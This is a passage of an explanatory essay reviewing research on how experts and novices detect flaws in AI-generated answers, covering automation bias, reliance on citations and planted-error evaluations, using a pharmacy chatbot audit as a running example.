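Suppose a pharmacist and a shop assistant read the same answer about ibuprofen, and only the pharmacist notices that it doesn't warn about warfarin. The pharmacist knows more facts, which could explain the difference. Psychologists who study expertise would add that knowledge also changes what people look for, so the two may judge the answer by different features. Most of the evidence for this comes from studies of physics problems and company accounts, and very little from language model answers.

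### Surface and deep features

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person grouped the problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil and paper, and then explained the groups.

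The undergraduates mostly sorted problems by surface features, meaning the objects in a problem, the physics terms it used or the physical arrangement it described. All eight paired two problems about rotating discs, and seven paired two about blocks on inclined planes. The doctoral students sorted by deep structure, meaning the law of physics needed to solve the problem. Six of them paired two problems that looked quite different but could both be solved with conservation of energy. Both groups made between eight and nine categories on average, but they shared only five of the 20 distinct categories. The doctoral students also took longer on their first sort, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

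For a second study, the team wrote 20 problems that deliberately mismatched surface features and physical laws. One beginner put two problems under "Conservation of Energy" because they mentioned energy, although solving them depended mainly on conservation of momentum. A fourth-year physics student combined the two approaches, sorting by law but splitting the force problems by the objects in them.

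A pharmacist might read answers about medicines in a similar way. One customer takes warfarin and asks about ibuprofen for back pain, and another takes apixaban and asks about aspirin for a headache. The questions have no drug in common, but a pharmacist would recognise the same bleeding risk in both and look for the same warning in each answer. A shop assistant might compare the first answer with an ibuprofen answer written for a customer who takes no other medicines, and find nothing missing.

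The physics result is well known but not clear-cut. *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* (2016) compares much larger classes with the original study, but does not test the original data statistically because that study had too few novices (eight). *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (2016) describes a replication with more novices, in which the advanced novices used both surface and deep features. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer write in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* that attempts to repeat the finding often fail because the result depends heavily on which problems people sort.

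Surface features can mislead experts too. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, asked people whether pairs of mechanics problems would be solved similarly. The experts relied mainly on deep structure, but they did clearly worse when surface similarities were present. A pharmacist could make the same kind of mistake when checking an answer that closely resembles the standard advice.

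### What financial auditors learn about errors

Financial auditors do work closer to the pharmacists' audit, since they also search plausible documents for mistakes. Tubbs (1992), in *The Effect of Experience on the Auditor's Organization and Amount of Knowledge*, gave 95 people at four levels of auditing experience 15 minutes to list errors that could occur when a typical company makes sales and collects payment. Those with more experience listed more errors, including more unusual ones, and fewer incorrect items. This knowledge should help them decide where to look, but Tubbs tested their recall, not whether they could find errors in a set of accounts.

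Experience seems to help only if it has taught people something the task requires. *Experience Effects in Auditing* (Bonner, 1990) compared managers, who typically had five to seven years of experience, with staff who had about two. Both groups had learned to assess the risk that a company's internal controls would miss an error. Only the managers had much experience of judging the risk that an auditor's own analysis of the figures would miss one. The managers were better at choosing and weighting cues, the features someone uses to reach a judgment, but only in the second task.

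Bonner also describes an earlier study by Butt, in which experienced auditors were better than inexperienced ones at judging how often different accounting errors occur, but no better at judging how often words occur. By the same reasoning, experienced pharmacists may not know how often chatbots invent references.

Reading more chatbot answers might not teach people how common each type of error is. Bonner, Libby and Nelson (1997) argue in *Audit Category Knowledge as a Precondition to Learning from Experience* that people need to know the categories of error before they can learn their frequencies from experience. A pharmacist who thinks of every bad answer as "wrong" may read hundreds and still not know whether omissions outnumber false statements. This is one reason to train scorers with a list of flaw types.

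Experience can also organise knowledge in a way that doesn't suit the task. Auditors mainly group errors in memory by the goal of the check, but audit plans usually group the work by type of transaction. Nelson, Libby and Bonner (1995) investigated this mismatch, which they suspected made it harder for auditors to use what they knew about how often errors occur.

### What has been tested on model answers

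To confirm that this explanation applies to chatbot answers, researchers would need to show that experts catch more flaws because they look at different features of an answer than novices do. Agarwal and colleagues measured how many flaws each group caught, but their only evidence of how the experts checked was the experts' own accounts. Martin-Boyle and colleagues recorded what NASA scientists said as they read, but did not record novices doing the same with those answers. Their best evidence fits the idea of deep features but comes from one answer, the one about microphones, where only the scientist noticed that the tests were in the wrong order.

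The claim that experts read a chatbot's answers for their underlying principles is still an inference from studies in physics and accounting. Tracking the eye movements or recording the spoken commentary of novices and experts as they read the same answers, with known errors, would test it much better. Researchers have studied more thoroughly which cues sway people who don't know the subject, because they can add or remove a cue and see what changes.

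### Fluent answers, explanations and sources

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. Twelve programmers then compared some of ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They overlooked misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time and preferred its answers 35% of the time. When asked why they had preferred wrong answers, they mentioned how comprehensive and well written those answers were.

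The study tested a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5, so we can infer little about current models from the 52% figure. Twelve people are also too few for a precise estimate of how often programmers miss errors. The researchers didn't vary writing style separately from content, so the programmers' explanations suggest what misled them but don't prove it.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, looked for such cues and then tested them. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of those the person submitted the same wrong answer. Participants talked about how the explanation, any contradictions and the sources affected their trust. One person accepted a calculation based on the wrong size for a Go board, then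 caught the error after checking the sources.

For the main experiment, the team recruited 308 American adults online and showed each of them eight answers from "Theta", a fictional language model. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The questions had two possible answers, so disagreeing with Theta amounted to flagging its answer as wrong. The table gives detection and false-alarm rates calculated from the published results.

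| What came with Theta's answer | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected right answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% | −11 points |
| An explanation | 17% | 22% | −5 points |
| Sources | 32% | 27% | +5 points |
| An explanation and sources | 23% | 20% | +3 points |

The negative differences mean that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. This happened because the team wanted people to need Theta's help, so they picked questions that fewer than half of a test group had answered correctly. The changes from row to row still show the effect of the cues, but the low detection rates don't show how well people would do on ordinary questions.

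Explanations mainly made people more willing to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. With sources, people rejected wrong answers ten points more often and right answers six points less often. But when an answer had both an explanation and sources, people rejected wrong answers about as often as when it had neither.

#### Contradictions that people accept

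Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One of them, written by Theta, put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of roughly half. People rejected answers with self-contradictory explanations 30% of the time, compared with 17% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

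That is a sizeable improvement, but people still accepted the contradictory answers 70% of the time. Someone can know enough to spot a contradiction and still miss it, perhaps because they never compare the two statements. The researchers didn't insert the contradictions, so other differences between the questions could explain part of the 13-point gap.

#### Sources that nobody opens

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, and only 45 opened one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still got the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't open any. More careful people may be more likely to open links, which could explain some of the difference.

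The links in this experiment led to real, relevant pages that mostly contained accurate information. Several participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer seem more credible, so invented or irrelevant sources could well do harm. Noting that an answer has references doesn't establish that they are real, relevant or accurate.

### Search results beside the answer

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared how people rated language model answers with and without search results. They had three language models write a correct answer, a slightly wrong one and a badly wrong one for each of 54 general questions. Each of 560 American adults rated the accuracy of nine answers on a scale from 1 to 5. One group saw only the questions and answers. Another also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search themselves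 and upload a screenshot of the results.

| Average accuracy rating | Correct answers | Slightly wrong answers | Badly wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Fixed search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search results lowered the ratings of wrong answers by roughly a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. The gap between correct and slightly wrong answers was 0.32 points without search results, 0.62 with fixed results, and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. Only people who ran their own searches rated correct answers higher than the control group did. Auditors need that benefit too, because checking should prevent false alarms as well as misses.

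Slightly wrong answers still scored about 3.4, above the middle of the scale, even though about nine in ten searches returned at least one result with the right answer. The ratings don't give a detection rate, because nobody had to decide whether an answer was flawed.

The questions were general and the participants weren't sorted by expertise, so the experiment can't show whether searching narrows the gap between experts and novices. It does support the pharmacists' rule that scorers copy out the leaflet passage they based each flag on, since many scorers might otherwise never open a link.

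### How sure people are

An auditor is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 80% of the verdicts they call 80% certain are correct. Most of the studies here asked for confidence on a short scale, such as 1 to 7, rather than as a percentage. They can show whether people are more confident when they are right, but not whether a particular level of confidence is justified.

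In the experiment with Theta, the cues raised confidence even when they didn't help. People who saw a wrong answer with an explanation and sources rated their confidence at 5.6 out of 7 on average, but only 23% of them answered correctly. People who saw a right answer with neither averaged 4.6, and 67% of them answered correctly. In the think-aloud study, Kim and colleagues had participants retry the questions with follow-up prompts. Participants kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Some said they felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated itself, which is poor evidence if the model makes the same mistake every time.

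In Nahar and colleagues' study, participants also became more confident when they ran their own searches, and this extra confidence was partly justified. But people who said they enjoyed hard thinking were more confident about every kind of answer, even though they did better than others only on the badly wrong ones.

#### Thirty-eight engineering students

Students can be good at catching errors in a subject they have studied. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four GPT-5.1 solutions to physics problems, two wrong and two right. All the students had taken, or were taking, a relevant course.

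They accepted a wrong solution in six of 76 judgments (7.9%) and rejected a correct one in 16 of 76 (21.1%). That is a detection rate of 92% and a false-alarm rate of 21%. (The paper's text says in one place that the students did worse on the wrong solutions, but its counts show the opposite.)

Those rates come from only four solutions, far too few to generalize to engineering problems as a whole. Twelve of the 16 false alarms came from a single question about electricity and magnetism, and a different question might have produced far fewer. The students also knew they were judging whether each solution was correct, which probably made them more suspicious than someone using a chatbot for homework.

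Students who used AI more often scored lower (a rank correlation of −0.36). Those who were more confident in their ability to detect AI errors also scored lower (−0.30), though this result is less certain. Heavy users may have been too suspicious of AI rather than too trusting, because the score counted both accepting wrong solutions and rejecting correct ones, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections. The correlation with AI use could also arise because weaker students use AI more. The students mostly reported high confidence whether they were right or wrong, including several of the six who accepted a wrong solution.

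#### Researchers who write code

In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 506 written accounts from a 2025 survey of researchers who program, most of them at American universities. Each person described one time they used an AI tool and how they decided whether its output was acceptable. The respondents had a median of six years' programming experience.

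Just over half of respondents said they ran the code, 23% inspected its output and 19% read the code itself. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% asked another person to check. The methods varied little with experience, and experienced programmers didn't report using more of them. One respondent admitted to reading less of the code as it grew longer and more complicated, and more often just running it to see what happened.

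The survey's categories are broad, so experts may still look at different things despite this result. One person might inspect a table to see whether it has the expected number of rows, while another checks that a matrix is symmetric when it should be. Both count as inspecting the output, though the second check requires more knowledge. The survey also relied on people's memories of a single occasion, and nobody verified whether the code they accepted was correct.

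Less experienced programmers were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task than in their own, while more experienced programmers were more confident in themselves. On the fitted trend, confidence in the AI and in oneself were equal at about 3.7 years of experience. Confidence in the AI stayed roughly level across experience, so the crossover came from experienced people's greater confidence in themselves. The study compared different people at one point in time, so it doesn't show that any individual stops deferring to AI after four years. It also doesn't show whose confidence was justified.

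People's confidence in their ability to evaluate the output was not clearly related to which checks they reported or how many they used. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI (correlation of 0.33) and in their own ability to do the task without it (0.30). Checks are most needed when people trust the tool, but that trust can apparently also make them feel sure they have checked well.

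The pharmacists therefore shouldn't let a confident scorer skip the second review. They could ask scorers to say how sure they are, as a percentage, of each verdict on the planted errors and verified sound answers, then compare those percentages with how often the verdicts were right. If a scorer is right on only 70% of the verdicts they call 95% certain, the pharmacists will know to discount that scorer's certainty.

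### Students who know the code is wrong

Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. The students wrote instructions for an AI model, which produced code. Whenever the code was correct, the researchers' software tried to replace it with a version containing a small bug, such as a loop that started one position too late or a counter that went up by two. The students had been told that the model was likely to make mistakes and to read its code carefully. They could also see when the code failed a test.

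The study therefore measures how students repair faulty code and can't provide a detection rate. When the first faulty code students saw contained an inserted bug, 68% edited the code themselves, compared with 45% when the model had made the error. Among those who edited, 92% fixed an inserted bug without going back to the model, compared with 63% for the model's own errors. The typical repair changed four characters for an inserted bug and 24 for one of the model's own errors.

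The researchers caution against treating this as a fair comparison of difficulty. They inserted bugs only when a student's instructions had already produced correct code, whereas the model's own errors often arose because the student had described the task badly. Still, most of these beginners could fix a small error once they had seen a test fail. An auditor reading a chatbot's advice has no such test result, so the hard part may be noticing the error. Testing that would require giving some students the same faulty code without the test results.

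In the same study, inserted bugs were small changes to code that otherwise worked, while the model's own errors often needed more extensive changes. The pharmacists' planted errors could differ from the chatbot's real ones in the same way. A single wrong number in an otherwise sound answer about methotrexate may be hard to notice, even though it is easy to correct. An answer that misunderstands the customer's question is harder to correct but may be easy to notice. If most of the chatbot's real flaws are misunderstandings, a detection rate based on altered numbers could be too high or too low.

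## When experts miss flaws

To find out what their scorers overlook, the pharmacists might ask a senior colleague to judge the same 200 answers and use those verdicts as reference labels. This works only if the colleague rarely makes mistakes.

Suppose the senior colleague has the same error rates as the first auditor in the pharmacy example, catching 24 of 40 flawed answers and wrongly flagging 8 of 160 sound ones. If the colleague's judgments are the answer key, a scorer who copied them all, including the mistakes, would appear perfect. A scorer who flagged exactly the 40 flawed answers would appear to have a detection rate of 75%, because they would repeat only 24 of the colleague's 32 flags. Their false-alarm rate would appear to be about 10%, because they would also flag 16 answers that the colleague passed.

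### Specialists checking claims in their own subjects

Deep research systems are AI programs that search the web, read many sources and write long reports with citations. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) had doctoral students check such reports on subjects they had published on. Each student wrote six research questions, received reports from three systems and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The main test covered 15 reports in five fields, including control theory and public health, which implies only about five students at three reports each.

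The researchers took about 40 sentences from each report, favouring those most important to its argument and those an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. The students labelled each sentence as supported, contradictory or inconclusive. The 621 sentences included 143 hidden tests with known answers. Of these, 23 were narrow claims that their cited sources supported, and 120 contained planted errors. One planted error swapped two papers, attributing each one's finding to the other. Another changed "about one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one per 300. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

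They judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%), although they reported high confidence. Marking every hidden claim as unsupported without reading it would have scored 84%.

That comparison is a little unfair to the students, who didn't know that most of the hidden claims were false, but it shows that their score depends mainly on how many planted errors they caught. They caught between 64 of the 120 errors (53%), if they got all 23 sound claims right, and 87 (73%), if they got every sound claim wrong. The detection rate would be about 57% if they wrongly rejected a fifth of the sound claims.

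These limits assume that students got credit for either "contradictory" or "inconclusive" when a claim contained a planted error. Huang and colleagues merge the two labels when they score software, but they don't say whether they did so for the students. If students had to choose the exact label, they may have noticed more errors than they got credit for.

The 60.8% figure also does not mean that experts misjudge four in ten ordinary claims. Leaving out the planted errors, about 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. A student who caught 53% of unsupported claims and raised no false alarms would judge about 87% of these claims correctly, but would still give nearly half of the flaws the wrong reference label.

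### When AI agents dispute the labels

Huang and colleagues then tested a procedure they call audit-then-score, in which reference labels stay open to challenge. The students' verdicts form the first set of labels. An AI agent, a program that searches for sources and reads them in several steps, then checks the same claims. When it disagrees with the current label, it submits its own verdict with supporting evidence. The student accepts the change only if the agent's case is stronger than the case for the current label. The researchers score the agent against the labels only after updating them.

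The students went through three rounds of disputes, each with a more capable agent. Huang and colleagues count four rounds because they include the unaided one. The students didn't know how good the agents were and were warned that both the agents' verdicts and their own could be wrong. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first round of disputes, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

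The students' final score is equivalent to judging 130 of the 143 claims correctly, so by then they had caught at least 107 of the 120 planted errors (89%). But they may have become too suspicious. They could have got the same score by catching every planted error and wrongly rejecting 13 of the 23 sound claims.

The published percentages for the first round of disputes convert to these counts.

| Student's unaided verdict | Agent's verdict | Claims | Student right after the round |
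|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The students accepted most of the agent's good corrections and rejected most of its bad ones. They ended the round with 115 correct verdicts, compared with 104 for the agent alone and 87 for the students alone.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the agents' evidence. Students were prompted to take a second look only when the agent disputed their verdict, so the fact that every correction came on a claim the agent had judged correctly doesn't show that rereading alone was useless. Students also learned from a dispute which of their verdicts to doubt, and some might have found the error from that hint alone. By the last round, they had also spent many hours with the same reports. The study couldn't separate these effects because it had no group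 that rechecked its verdicts without an agent and no group that learned only which claims were in dispute. The evidence probably helped a good deal, since checking these claims often meant finding and comparing several technical papers.

The disputes took less time than the original labelling, with the three rounds together taking about a third of the experts' total time. The number of claims needing a student's attention fell from 621 to 361, then to 247 and 182.

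Huang and colleagues also found reason to doubt the reference labels in ExpertQA, a dataset that other researchers already use. It contains language model answers to questions written by experts, with a factual verdict on each sentence. The team ran its own checking agent on 200 sentences that the original annotators had called definitely correct or definitely incorrect, and the agent disagreed with 90 of the labels. The team set aside 14 of those sentences because they made no checkable claim, then gave 30 of the other 76 to new experts, who saw neither verdict. The new experts agreed with the agent on 28. In one case, the original annotators had accepted a statement that in-memory databases don't save data to disk, although many can. The new experts were allowed to use language models, so they may have shared some of the agent's mistakes. Even so, the original labels would be a poor standard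 for measuring an auditor.

### Experts checking an AI judge

Experts can also miss errors when reviewing another scorer's work. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) recruited 12 people with a university degree and teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, from 1 to 5. The participants first scored the videos alone. They then saw an AI judge's scores and explanations, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own.

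The researchers planted errors by changing some of the judge's scores by at least two points. They excluded any error that a viewer needed outside knowledge to detect, and 26 valid errors remained after screening. The participants were told to verify the judge's scores and not copy them, but they didn't know about the planted errors.

Participants disagreed with the planted scores 44% of the time and with the judge's sound scores 10% of the time. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. They noticed undeserved praise (51%) more often than undeserved criticism (40%). Lack of subject knowledge can't easily explain the misses, because everything needed to spot the errors was in the videos. Some participants may have found a planted score defensible, since their unaided scores agreed only moderately with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38).

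Participants seldom changed their own scores, revising 17% when the judge's score was sound and 21% when it was a planted error. This isn't necessarily a fault, since keeping one's own score is often the right response to a bad suggestion. But it makes revisions a poor guide to which of the judge's scores participants doubted. Dong and colleagues could measure detection only because they also asked participants about their agreement with each score.

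The judge also caught a factual error that all 12 participants had missed when working alone. A video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, wrongly placed DNA copying in the first phase of division instead of before it. One participant commented that they didn't know enough to assess the point. If the participants' unanimous verdict had been the reference label, the judge's correct flag would have counted as a false alarm.

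### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Auditors who check an answer against its sources can still go wrong if they misjudge what a source establishes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, an AI system that answers questions about skin disease and shows passages from its sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and cited passages, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own.

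Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Chanda and colleagues measured these two kinds of decision separately because the average gain combines them.

When physicians were wrong at first and CORA was right, they switched to CORA's answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). This share is called relative AI reliance. When physicians were right at first and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%), a share called relative self-reliance. An ideal user would score 100% on both measures, while someone who always deferred to CORA would score 100% on the first and zero on the second.

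Both rates depended strongly on whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| | Physician saw support | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Relying on apparent support was generally sensible. When the physician saw support and only one of the two was right, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times. Physicians were arguably too stubborn when they saw no support, because CORA was still right twice as often, 50 times to 25. But apparent support misled them badly in the cases an auditor has to catch, where CORA was wrong.

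The researchers didn't assign support at random, so the table doesn't prove that a convincing citation caused physicians to give up right answers. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already half persuaded by it may have rated more generously. Physicians whose first answer was a guess may have been more likely both to see support and to switch. The 35% comes from only 23 cases, and its interval runs from 17% to 53%. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the exam key, so if the key was out of date, the passage may have supported a correct answer.

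The study had no group that answered twice without CORA, but reconsidering a question seems to have done little good by itself. In 44 cases, the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, and no physician then found the right one. Seeing CORA's wrong answer may have discouraged them from looking for another.

The pharmacists ask scorers to copy out a leaflet passage for each flag, but a scorer could make the same mistake by copying one that is merely on the right topic. For example, a sentence about ibuprofen and stomach ulcers doesn't prove that the chatbot gave the wrong maximum dose. A second reader should therefore check whether each passage proves that the flag is correct.

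### Does experience protect experts?

Automation bias means accepting an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Researchers distinguish commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, from omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. A pharmacist who approves a bad answer only because a model judge flagged no problems has made an omission error.

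The best-known figures come from a mammogram experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, before most of the language models discussed here existed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each looked. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

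| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The drop in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions probably overstates the harm done by wrong advice, because the higher accuracy includes any help the radiologists got from right advice. Comparing their ratings after wrong advice with their unaided ratings of the same images would probably show a smaller loss. The researchers also gave the radiologists reason to trust the suggestions first, then made wrong ones common (30% of the last 40).

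Experience gave much better protection in a study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI findings. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 63% among the very experienced. Each group made only 30 such readings in each condition, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the experts. The AI's findings may also have been easier to check, since the AI marked a specific place for readers to inspect.

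Software that helps weaker readers of medical images can make the best readers miss more. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an older study by Povyakalo and colleagues of software that marks suspicious areas on the images. The software raised detection by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling healthy images from diseased ones, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best readers. An average over all the readers would have hidden this drop.

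Part of the problem may be deference to advice in general, rather than to automation. Roy and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave clinicians advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about the same amount under either label. If the pharmacists show a scorer a senior colleague's verdict before the scorer has reached one, the scorer may defer to it in the same way.

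#### Pathologists and a fallible AI

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a working AI system that made its own mistakes. Twenty-eight pathology professionals, more than half with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the estimates with the AI's prediction beside each image. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for a type of genetic test.

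With the AI's help, participants' estimates were closer to the truth on average. But in 67 of 560 assessments, participants moved across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. These moves turned 38 right answers wrong and 29 wrong answers right, so by this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good.

Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 harmful changes as an automation bias rate of 7%. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 35% in CORA because the two figures have different denominators. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the participant was already wrong, while the 35% is the share of right answers that physicians abandoned when the system was wrong. As a share of all decisions, the CORA figure would be 17 of 736, or about 2%. Some of the pathology changes may also have happened without the AI, because people who estimate a percentage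 twice don't always give the same number. No group repeated the task unaided, so we don't know how often this happened.

More experienced participants relied on the AI a little less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its prediction) to 1 (adopting it completely), reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. The fitted difference between people with under 5 years of experience and those with over 15 was therefore about 0.18, compared with an average reliance of 0.51. Relying less helps only when the AI is wrong, and this measure combines reliance on good and bad advice.

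Time pressure increased reliance slightly, from 0.48 to 0.54, when participants had ten seconds per image. There were 19 harmful changes both with and without the time limit, but the wrong estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it. A scorer with 200 answers to finish by Friday might similarly rely more on a model judge's verdicts.

Teaching experts about AI doesn't seem to reliably keep them from missing flaws. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier study in which flawed suggestions from a language model lowered the accuracy of participants who had received AI-literacy training. Accuracy might have fallen further without the training, so the result doesn't show that the training was useless.

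### Just outside the field

Experts may be most likely to miss flaws when a question looks like their own work but isn't. In *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, Mars (2026) argues that experts do worse than novices on problems that resemble familiar ones but have different causes. Familiar vocabulary leads the expert to a quick interpretation that feels too certain to check. Thinking harder may not help, because the expert is still reasoning with the wrong model. A novice has no such model and is more likely to proceed cautiously.

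Cats break down paracetamol poorly, and even a small amount can kill them. Suppose someone asks a pharmacy chatbot how much to give a cat, and it scales down a child's dose by weight. A pharmacist who works only with people might miss the error, because the arithmetic would look familiar and the small dose might seem cautious. A shop assistant who doesn't know how to calculate a dose might look up the answer instead and find the warning.

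Mars offers a theory and reports no new data. Not all of the supporting examples show that experts do worse than novices, which is a much stronger claim than that experts lose some of their advantage. For instance, surgeons recommend surgery more often than other doctors do for identical cases. That suggests training shapes judgment, but it doesn't show that an untrained person would choose better.

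In a pilot for their study, Huang and colleagues used some checkers who specialised in training language models with reinforcement learning and others who specialised in having models look up documents. Specialists who checked a report on the other topic were often slower and made more errors, although both topics belong to language model research. The researchers give no figures and didn't compare the specialists with novices.

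Adding a second expert didn't reliably help. A second expert with a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without improving accuracy. Faculty and other senior researchers often paid less attention to fine detail than current doctoral students did, so the team recruited doctoral students for the main study. By the same reasoning, a community pharmacist with 20 years' experience may be the wrong person to supply reference labels for answers about a new cancer drug.

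### When experts can't agree on a criterion

The pharmacists could replace their senior colleague with a panel and use its majority verdict, but a panel doesn't help if its members understand a criterion differently. Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *AMLworld-Compact*, where they examined how language models explain their verdicts on possible money laundering. Seven models read descriptions of simulated bank transactions and decided whether a particular transfer was illicit. The researchers then examined the models' traces, the reasoning the models write out before answering.

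One criterion, Match, was whether a trace pointed to structural signs of laundering, such as money from several accounts collecting in one account and then spreading out again. Three people scored 28 traces on it, with a kappa of only 0.10. The kappa may understate how often they agreed, because there were so few traces and the verdicts may have been lopsided. Still, a kappa this low gives little reason to expect that another three raters would reach the same majority verdicts.

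Automatic scorers agreed much better on the same criterion. Three model judges and a simple word-matching program had a kappa of 0.64 across a separate set of 1,000 traces. That doesn't make their labels a better reference, because the model judges were not given the transactions. They could agree that a trace mentioned money collecting in one account, but they could not check whether any had.

The word-matching results show that such mentions prove little. A stricter version of the check, which required a trace to name enough transaction features, laundering types and structural signs, passed 84.5% of the traces that ended in a correct verdict and 56.2% of those that ended in a wrong one. A rater who rewards a trace for sounding like an investigator's report would therefore pass many wrong answers. Pharmacists would have the same problem with a criterion such as "explains the risk clearly",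 because a chatbot can meet it while describing the wrong risk.

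## Combining novices, experts and AI assistance

If a second expert tends to miss the same flaws as the first, the pharmacists may gain more by adding a different kind of auditor. This could be a customer who uses the chatbot, a shop assistant who could learn to check it, or another AI system. The pharmacists then have to decide which work to give each auditor.

### What users notice

Ordinary users sometimes audit a system without anyone asking them to. In September 2020 a doctoral student, Colin Madland, posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's software cropped the preview to show only Madland. Other users began testing the software. One test used an image with Barack Obama's face at one end and Mitch McConnell's at the other, and the preview favoured McConnell whichever end he was at. Twitter had said it tested the software for bias before release. The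 company dropped automatic cropping in May 2021.

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) uses this and other cases to define everyday auditing, in which people detect, question and come to understand a system's harmful behaviour through daily use. Professional auditors can't foresee every use that people will find for a system. The paper describes a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software, then learned after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

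These cases show that users find flaws that professionals overlook, but not how often. The best-known cases became known because they attracted attention, and nobody counted the complaints that turned out to be unfounded, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The number of complaints is also a poor guide to how common a flaw is. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, collected 17,984 tweets from four such audits and identified five roles that tweets played: proposing explanations, gathering evidence, supplying context, spreading the word and expressing emotion. The last two seemed especially important for getting a response from companies and authorities. A flaw could therefore become famous from a few screenshots. The pharmacists should treat customers' complaints only as ideas for test cases.

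### Teenagers who audited TikTok

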